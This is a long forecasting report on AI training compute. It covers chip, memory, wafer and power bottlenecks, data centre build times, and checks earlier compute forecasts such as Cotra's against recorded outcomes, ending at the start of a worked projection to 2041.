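Sales growth may already be slowing further, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Google's supply has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total and more than all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data for 2022 and 2023 combined.

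In an older Epoch AI series, the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, so 2.5-fold growth looks more like a return to the earlier pace than a collapse. In the same series, older chip generations tended to contribute less than half of the total about four years after their introduction. Ignoring retirements therefore makes little difference to the fast-growing rows of the table, but more to the last row.

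### Wafers, packaging and memory

Making an AI chip takes several steps at different companies. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers in a fabrication plant, or fab. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC then mounts processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. The processors leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and TSMC packages them about eight weeks before it ships.

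Epoch AI estimated the supply of each component for chips produced in 2025, and the share that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | World supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

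Packaging was the tightest of these constraints in late 2024 and early 2025. Using the midpoints of estimated ranges, TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from about 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. If capacity keeps nearly doubling each year and each wafer carries the same computing power, packaging would allow a training run of close to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That rate is hard to sustain for five years, but the growth since 2023 shows that capacity can expand quickly.

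High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. In 2025, US export controls gave American buyers slight, one-time relief by shutting Chinese companies out of the market. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone.

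Newer chips have only slightly reduced the memory needed per unit of computing power. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the same peak speed as an H100. The B300 has 288 gigabytes and about 2.5 times the speed, or 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, which is 18 per cent less than the H200. Memory makers therefore have to expand almost as fast as computing power grows. Micron estimated that the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may account for part of that increase.

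If memory output grows 1.5-fold a year and the memory per H100-equivalent stays the same, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If output doubles every year, it would use 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. These machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and reaching good yields takes longer, so lines ordered in 2026 will mostly help from 2028.

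Processor wafers have been easier to get, because AI designers can outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. The supply they can take from those makers is large but finite. Blackwell delivers about 25 per cent more 16-bit speed per unit of silicon area than the H100 did three years earlier, an improvement of 8 per cent a year. Rubin moves to a 3-nanometre process and should do better. If computing power per wafer rises by 15 per cent a year, AI's use of wafers has to grow 2.2-fold a year for sales to keep growing 2.5-fold. That use would rise from 12 per cent of 2025 capacity in 2025 to 26 per cent in 2026, 57 per cent in 2027 and more than 100 per cent in 2028.

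Epoch AI also expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. The table below shows what the existing fabs could support, assuming the same 15 per cent yearly gain and one-twelfth share for the largest run. The 2035 figures count only chips sold in the previous five years.

| AI's share of 2025 wafer capacity | Largest run in 2030 | Largest run in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
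| Up to half | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Up to all | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |

The second row is an extreme case, because it leaves no advanced processors for phones, computers or networks. Chip makers will build more fabs, and if they doubled the number of wafers available throughout 2031 to 2035, the figures for 2035 would double. Without new fabs, the largest training run could grow only about twofold in the first half of the 2030s, less than developers have recently achieved in one year.

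### Electricity and the largest sites

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives figures from November 2026 for each site's IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

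| Site | IT power now, megawatts | Planned IT power, megawatts | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 | 2028 |

San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates power mostly from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 per cent of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the first two sites is therefore uncertain.

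Colossus 2 has less electrical power than New Carlisle but leads in computing power, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per watt. It draws about 0.63 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Hyperion, where Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, should need only 0.44 kilowatts for each.

Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Epoch AI fitted the computing trend to just ten observations, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. It estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 when it randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect uncertainty in them. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend when Hyperion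 and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open. After reviewing known projects, it considers growth faster than the trend unlikely before 2029.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose dataset covers over 500 systems, projects to June 2030. If its trends continue, including the yearly doubling of power needs, the leading system would then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Working back from 9 gigawatts at that rate gives 0.75 gigawatts for November 2026 and 2.25 for June 2028. New Carlisle already exceeds the first figure, and Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size matches the second, so construction has kept up with the projection so far.

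A 9-gigawatt site would have about 6.9 gigawatts for its hardware if overheads add 30 per cent. At Hyperion's efficiency, that would run 16 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.6 months. If operations per joule keep doubling every 2.7 years after Hyperion opens, the total would rise to about 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Powering the world's stock of AI chips is probably harder than powering one site. If AI received half of 2025's wafer capacity, the stock would reach about 420 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. At 0.44 kilowatts each, they would draw 185 gigawatts before cooling, several times what AI uses today. If operators could power only 100 gigawatts of hardware, the stock would be limited to about 230 million H100-equivalents and the largest training run to 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On these assumptions, electricity would limit training in 2030 more than wafers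 would.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. Even at 100 megawatts each, they would together need more than 35 gigawatts. Companies will probably delay or abandon some of these projects. Developers of the largest campuses plan to generate their own electricity off the grid, which avoids waiting for a connection but requires building a power plant as well.

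### Restrictions on building

Permits can take longer than construction. Reviews under the main US environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although the present US government wants data centres built faster. US rules matter most because 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022.

A single state's restrictions can delay particular developers, but slowing the largest training run for years would probably take restrictions across several states or a shortage of generating equipment. A pause in grid connections in Texas, for example, could hold up two of the biggest expansions expected in late 2027: Google's Goodnight site, with 2 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's addition at Abilene, with 1.5 million. But none of the five largest planned sites in the table is in Texas, and a site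 with its own power plant could escape a pause that applied only to the grid.

Export controls have already had a larger effect on China, which has received only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Training across several sites

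A developer with one-twelfth of a stock of 420 million H100-equivalents would have 35 million, more than nine times Hyperion's computing capacity. A training run of that size would need either a single site of 8 or 9 gigawatts or several campuses. Training across campuses is uncommon today, though developers have demonstrated it at smaller scales.

In each training step, every chip processes part of a batch of text. The chips then combine their changes to the model's parameters before the next step begins. If more chips share the same batch, each has less to calculate, but exchanging the results takes about as long as before, so the chips spend more of their time waiting.

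Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that these exchanges limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Unavoidable delays in each step would prevent runs larger than 2 × 10³¹ FLOP from finishing in time, a limit called the "latency wall". Hyperion could reach the lower threshold on its own, since its 3.7 million H100-equivalents would perform 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months. Larger batches would help by giving each chip more work per exchange, but beyond some size the model learns little more from increasing them, and nobody knows how large batches can usefully get.

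Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Suppose two sites train a model with 10 trillion parameters and exchange a 16-bit number for each parameter every 30 seconds. That is 20 terabytes per exchange, or about 5.3 terabits a second in each direction, which modern optical cables can carry. These figures do not rule out training across ten sites, though that would need a more complicated network, and a failure at any site could interrupt the run.

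### The 2024 estimate for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a study Epoch AI published in 2024 before most of the present building boom, examined the limits set by electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, threefold growth a year would now be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

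The main supply problem has since moved from packaging to memory, and will probably move to wafers next, but the estimate is still reasonable. The calculations above for memory, wafers and electricity mostly give between 1.5 and 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Paying for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP now looks like the harder problem. If a developer that owns its hardware got 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and that figure doubles every three years, the run would cost about $70 billion in 2030. That is 1.4 times what OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. The study assessed technical feasibility, and a developer able to carry out such a run might still decide not to.

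### How longer building times slow investment

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argue that growth will slow even if no input runs out, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for a much bigger one. They cite the disbelief at Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time in years |
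|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From these stages, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and Edelman and Ho assumed that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 5.3 years to grow 67-fold and would reach a trillion dollars in late 2030. After including lead times, they put the date at around 2035.

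Adding a year once for each tenfold increase does not reproduce that result. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delay would be 1.8 years and the trillion-dollar stock would arrive in 2032. The delays have to accumulate, because each round of investment waits for the round before it. If growth without delays takes n years at a yearly factor g, and each tenfold increase lengthens lead times by L years, the total delay is approximately

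**delay = L × log₁₀(g) × n² / 2**

After t years' worth of growth, the stock has grown tenfold t × log₁₀(g) times, so the next year's worth takes L × t × log₁₀(g) years longer. Adding up this extra time from t = 0 to t = n gives the formula. With L = 1, g = 2.2 and n = 5.3, the delay is 4.9 years, which moves the date to late 2035.

Edelman and Ho are not consistent about L. Most of their argument uses a year for each tenfold increase, but near the end of the article they write that lead times might increase by 4 months instead of 8. The difference between a year and 8 months may come from the unit. Because chips improve over time, a tenfold increase in computing power costs less than ten times as much, so a year per tenfold increase in dollars could be about 8 months per tenfold increase in computing power. The table shows how much the value of L matters and includes a case in which spending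 grows faster.

| Growth per year without delays | Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar stock without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 12 months | late 2030 | late 2035 |
| 2.2× | 8 months | late 2030 | early 2034 |
| 2.2× | 4 months | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 3.1× | 12 months | early 2029 | mid-2032 |

The last row uses the planned increase in OpenAI's computing budget from $16 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's stock of chips has also grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. It had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, worth $34 billion at $20,000 each, compared with $22 billion on their trend.

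Edelman and Ho discuss several objections themselves. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size would typically take up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better ways to predict a model's economic value could let investors decide without waiting for its release. Large sites also open in phases. At New Carlisle, Anthropic can use and earn money from the early buildings while Amazon finishes the rest. The site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents running in June 2025 and 690,000 by March 2026, and should have 1.7 million in 2028. Phasing does not remove every delay, since builders may want to learn from the first buildings before starting later ones.

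Construction since then has been at the fast end of their estimates. Epoch AI's dashboard puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at 2.1 years, measured from the first land clearing until total facility power passes one gigawatt, which can be well before the whole campus is complete. Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, and Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. It has 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.15 gigawatts in total with a 40 per cent overhead.

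The claim about investors has held up less well so far, because companies have ordered the next generation of sites before the current one has paid for itself. This weakens the case for a slowdown before 2028, but investors may become more cautious as the amounts invested grow.

Delays make a large difference to forecasts for 2030. OpenAI would have $770 billion worth of computing by mid-2030 with 2.2-fold growth and no delays, but about $190 billion with a year's delay per tenfold increase. If each H100-equivalent costs $6,300 and one training run uses a third of the chips for 8.6 months, the delays reduce the largest run from 3.2 × 10²⁹ to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These figures are rough because a real stock includes older chips that cost more per H100-equivalent.

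By 2035, a trillion dollars could buy about 500 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the same assumptions. But half of 2025's wafer capacity would supply only about 870 million to the whole world between 2031 and 2035. One developer would need more than half of them, so a trillion-dollar stock requires new fabs as well as investors willing to wait for returns.

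Building data centres quickly does little to relieve a wafer shortage, because a new fab needs specialised equipment and takes time to reach good yields. If AI uses up the existing wafer capacity around 2028, a fab begun in 2027 would not relieve the shortage until 2031 or 2032. Chip makers therefore have to decide how much capacity to build for the early 2030s before they know whether AI revenue will support it.

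## How earlier forecasts of compute turned out

We can now check earlier forecasts of chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress for 2024 and 2025. The most influential are in Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train "transformative" AI, with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and then calculated when someone could afford it. She based the compute estimate on comparisons with the human brain and its evolution, and the date on her forecasts of price, spending and algorithmic progress.

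In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests). Rose Hadshar worked with the institute to convert some of the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The table compares both sets of forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the brackets give a range roughly equivalent to a 90 per cent interval.

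| Quantity | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 and about 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, renting H100s |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | 2.5 years across chip generations, 1.7 years since 2023 (purchase price only) |
| Ceiling on FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ | – | Too early to tell |
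| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 ($10–70 million) | $0.6–0.8 billion in 2025 |
| Doubling time of that cost | About 2 years after 2025 | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | 6.6 months in recent data |
| Compute of the largest run (price × spending) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ in 2024 (GPT-4.5), 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 (Grok 4) |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) | About 7.6 months |

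### Cotra's errors on price and spending

Cotra's compute forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was only 20 per cent below the estimate for Grok 4. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. A dollar bought nearly twice as many operations as she expected, but Grok 4, the largest known run, cost less than she expected. Its compute would have cost about $680 to $770 million at 2025 rental prices, or about $560 million for a company that owned the hardware. Cotra used 2020 dollars, so correcting for inflation makes both errors somewhat larger but doesn't change the 20 per cent gap.

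How accurate Cotra's forecast looks also depends on when one checks it. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Someone who looked only at models released by the end of 2024 would have concluded that Cotra had been far too optimistic.

In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Hadshar reports that Cotra gave three reasons. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100 she had used as a reference. Large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and utilisation seemed to have risen from a third to perhaps a half. At the midpoints of the two "two to three times" ranges, the corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4.

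Three sensible corrections in the same direction made the forecast worse, and the revised figure was four to five times too high. A developer using 16-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation would have needed H100s at 47 cents an hour to reach it, but owning one cost about $1.42 an hour. The discounts for large buyers may have shrunk as demand outgrew supply.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar has no practical effect on a forecast to 2041. If the price of compute halved every 2.5 years, FLOP per dollar would not reach the ceiling until about 2078. Reaching it would also require a very different kind of chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 45 million joules, so even with free hardware a chip would have to perform 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. That is almost 80 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit of present technology.

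Cotra assumed that spending on training runs would double every six months until 2025. As of 2020, the most expensive published run, for DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar, had cost roughly $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Ten doublings would bring that to about $1 billion by 2025. She expected slower growth after that, to $100 billion by 2040.

Cotra based the 2040 figure on company finances. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. She thought that a large company could also borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value for a promising enough project. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative model, including about $100 billion on training compute.

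It is too early to say whether spending on single runs has slowed as Cotra expected. On her forecast path, a run in 2026 costs $1.4 billion. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs cost as much per hour as GB200s did to own in 2025 (about $2.27), a 100-day run would have cost around $550 million and a nine-month run $1.5 billion. If spending per run had grown 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached more than $2 billion. But other developers may have spent more than OpenAI, and spending across the industry has not slowed. The same four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is more than twice the minimum cash holdings she listed.

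### Why the superforecasters expected so little

The superforecasters made their predictions two years after Cotra and for an earlier date, but their spending forecasts were much less accurate. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had cost about $40 million, and OpenAI had probably trained it before the tournament closed in October 2022. The top of their range was $70 million, but GPT-4.5 would have cost between $200 million and $900 million at 2024 rental prices.

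Hadshar quotes comments from the participants that help explain this. Some argued that costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years. Others mentioned budget cuts at technology companies or a shortage of training text, and one expected GPT-4 to be little larger than DeepMind's earlier model Chinchilla. The participants were mostly looking at published models, whereas Cotra had allowed for unpublished runs that might already be two to eight times as large as AlphaStar's.

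The tournament also asked for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor. One participant complained that most forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so their prices for 2024 were higher than those of chips already on sale. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best-value GPU provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for 2024, which converts to 7 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI's estimate appears to leave out low utilisation and most running costs. The superforecasters' figure looks good, partly by accident, for a training budget that has to cover these.

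The median doubling time of 4.1 years comes from comparing the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so it will take much longer to test. Recent progress has been faster than any doubling time in the range of 2.6 to 7.5 years would imply, though chip progress could still slow.

Cotra and the superforecasters disagree much more about spending than about the price of compute. Cotra assumes that a dollar will buy 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by 2040, 2.4 times the superforecasters' 1.0 × 10¹⁹. She assumes the largest run will cost $100 billion, more than 700 times their $130 million. The superforecasters' figures imply a largest run of 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2040, which GPT-6 Astra may already have exceeded.

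### Warnings that growth would soon end

Other researchers predicted that the growth in training compute would stop within a few years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that compute in the largest experiments doubled about every 3.5 months. That is a tenfold rise each year. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The remaining time is then

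**years left = log₁₀(highest affordable cost / present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost**

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million. If a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon, the trend could last 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government willing to spend 1 per cent of US GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain it for five to six years. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three to four years. Carey gave a full range of 3.5 to 10 years and described these figures as upper bounds.

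The trend ended, probably around 2018, long before cost would have stopped it. If it had continued until private companies reached the $20 billion limit in early 2022, the largest training run would have used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Google's PaLM, released that spring, used 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 450 times less. Even Grok 4, released three years later, used less than half the compute Carey had projected for 2022, and it cost less than a twentieth of the $20 billion limit.

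In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) found that progress in each of the five applications they examined relied heavily on more computing power. Extrapolating from this, they argued that progress along the same lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". According to a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2020), deep learning needs more computing power because its models have more parameters than other models and need more data to train.

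Thompson and colleagues gave no date for the limits they predicted in 2020, so their argument is hard to score. The largest known training run now uses about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, also from 2020, so the limits were further away than their word "rapidly" suggests. They also said that continued progress would need far more efficient methods, either within deep learning or outside it. Developers have since found many such methods within deep learning, while also using much more compute.

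Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in *AI and Compute* that the growth rate could not continue for long and that a slowdown might already have begun. To project costs, they assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that its price would stay constant. Starting from GPT-3's cost of $4.6 million in mid-2020, those assumptions give a cost of more than $900 billion by mid-2025, when the actual figure was below $1 billion.

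Lohn and Musser's own data implied slower growth than the 3.4-month doubling trend. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the best-known model of 2012, which is about 19 doublings in eight years, or one every five months. Training compute for language models has continued to double about every five months since then. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that growth had slowed, but it has remained very fast.

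CSET's summary of the report lists three causes of a slowdown: the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of training very large models. Chip supply did become a serious constraint, but only after demand had grown far beyond its 2022 level. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. The shortages since 2023 make that look mistaken, at least for computing power overall.

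All these warnings involved a real limit. But when the fastest version of a trend becomes too expensive, growth can slow to a rate that buyers can sustain for several more years instead of nearly stopping.

### Effective compute

Because algorithms improve, a forecast of FLOP alone does not tell us what a model will be able to do. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, published by Open Philanthropy, combines compute and algorithms in one quantity:

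**effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 1.3 times a year. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown that compared six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part.

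Algorithmic progress in frontier models has been closer to threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes this to better training techniques and data, and gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek's changes to model design as an example. Physical compute grew 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. With algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year, effective compute would have grown about 6,000-fold over the same period, and with threefold progress, more than 400,000-fold.

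In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives this as the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. He considers her price and spending forecasts impressive. His explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the image classification task, while frontier AI still had many left.

Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 check of Davidson's model. Davidson assumed that world output would grow by 3 per cent a year, the share of output spent on computing by 19 per cent and the share of computing used for training by about 55 per cent. Together these would raise spending on the largest training run 1.9-fold a year. Davidson capped the share used for training at 10 per cent, so growth in physical compute would drop to around 25 per cent a year after about 2029.

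Alexander also calls Davidson's spending forecast close, but small yearly differences compound. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Over five years, that gives 3.2 times as much spending as growth of 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent rate of 3.5-fold a year gives 21 times as much. Neither Davidson nor Cotra included longer training runs, which also added to compute.

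Crox found that effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth. That figure may be a slip, since he also gives 3.6 for the actual growth of physical compute, and Davidson's assumptions fit 2.5 better.

The new growth rates explain only part of the change in Crox's dates. Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy around 2040, and updating the growth rates moved this to late 2034. Crox reached about 2030 only after he also made a large cut to the compute needed for full automation, based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could do 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Astral Codex Ten attributes the earlier date to the growth rates alone, which overstates the role of algorithmic progress.

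The threefold rate is uncertain. Some improvements, such as the Transformer design, help large models more than small ones, so no single multiplier fits every size. Others come from tuning one family of models and may not carry over to the next. Crox used only 1.5-fold progress in his conservative scenario, partly because critics argue that Epoch AI's method overestimates the rate.

Even so, forecasts that leave out algorithmic progress would get dates badly wrong. The think tank CNAS (2024) thought effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. The table shows how long this would take from GPT-4 at different constant growth rates.

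| Growth of physical compute per year | No algorithmic progress | 1.3× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 11 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 1.5× | 34 years | 21 years | 9 years |
| 1.26× (only FLOP per dollar grows) | 60 years | 28 years | 10 years |

The choice of algorithmic rate changes the date by a few years if physical compute keeps growing quickly, but by decades if that growth slows. The choice therefore matters more for the late 2030s than it did for 2025. The middle and right columns may be too optimistic about a slowdown, however, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress.

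Raw compute is still the right quantity for some questions, such as how many chips and how much electricity developers will need, or which models will exceed a legal threshold in FLOP.

### How errors grow over 15 years

If the true yearly growth factor is g and the forecaster assumes h, the forecast is wrong after n years by a factor of

**(g / h)ⁿ**

An error in the starting level stays the same size, while an error in the growth rate compounds. The next table applies this to the disagreements above.

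| Input | Two assumptions | Growth over 15 years | Difference in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ or 8 × 10¹⁷ | – | 2× |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 or 4.1 years | 64× or 13× | 5× |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 or 8.4 years | 181× or 3.4× | 52× |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 3× or 1.3× | 14 million× or 51× | 280,000× |

The last row exaggerates the likely error, because threefold progress a year may not last for 15 years. If it lasted for five years and then fell to 1.3-fold, the total gain would be about 3,400-fold, still 65 times the gain at 1.3-fold throughout. A forecaster therefore needs a range for how long fast growth lasts as well as for its rate, and this applies to spending too.

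The starting price needs only a narrow range, roughly from the cost of renting to the cost of owning, and the doubling time of FLOP per dollar needs a moderate range. Spending and algorithmic progress need much wider ranges. Spending is the most important input to a forecast of physical compute alone, while algorithmic progress matters only indirectly, by changing how much developers are willing to pay.

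Cotra let users change her inputs, but the model still gave less than a 10 per cent chance of timelines as short as today's median, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for price and algorithmic progress. Drawing these inputs from ranges would have shown more clearly how much the answer depended on them.

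Forecast ranges help only if they are wide enough. The superforecasters gave a range for the cost of the largest training run only about two years ahead, and the true cost was probably at least three times the top of that range.

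## A worked projection to 2041

A forecaster can estimate the compute of the largest training run in 2041 in two ways. The budget route multiplies the money spent on the run by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The stock route estimates how many of the world's AI chips one run can use. Since someone has to pay for those chips, the two answers should roughly agree. If they don't, an input is wrong or the two routes describe different buyers.

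### Inputs

| Input | Value | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2026 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | From the price of a chip to the cost of a training run |
| Utilisation | 35% | From the price of a chip to the cost of a training run |
| Working life of a chip | 5 years | From the price of a chip to the cost of a training run |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 3 years (2.2 to 4.5) | Whether chips will keep improving until the late 2030s |
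| Industry's AI capital expenditure in 2026 | $1 trillion | How much money could be spent |
| Chips sold in 2026 | 33 million H100-equivalents | Chips, memory, electricity and building time |
| Leading developer's share of the world's chips | one quarter | Chips, memory, electricity and building time |
| Share of those chips used for the run | one third | Measuring how fast training compute has grown, and why |
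| Length of the run | 8.6 months | Measuring how fast training compute has grown, and why |

All amounts are in 2026 dollars. The one-quarter and one-third shares have the weakest support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, so a quarter assumes that chips become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. With that split, a run on a third of its chips would occupy two-thirds of its research chips for most of a year.

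### The budget route

If FLOP per dollar doubles every T years, its value in a given year is

**FLOP per dollar = 5 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((year − 2026) / T)**

With a doubling time of 2.5 years, a dollar buys 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2041, 64 times as much as in 2026. The next table shows how much compute three budgets buy at doubling times of 2, 2.5 and 3 years.

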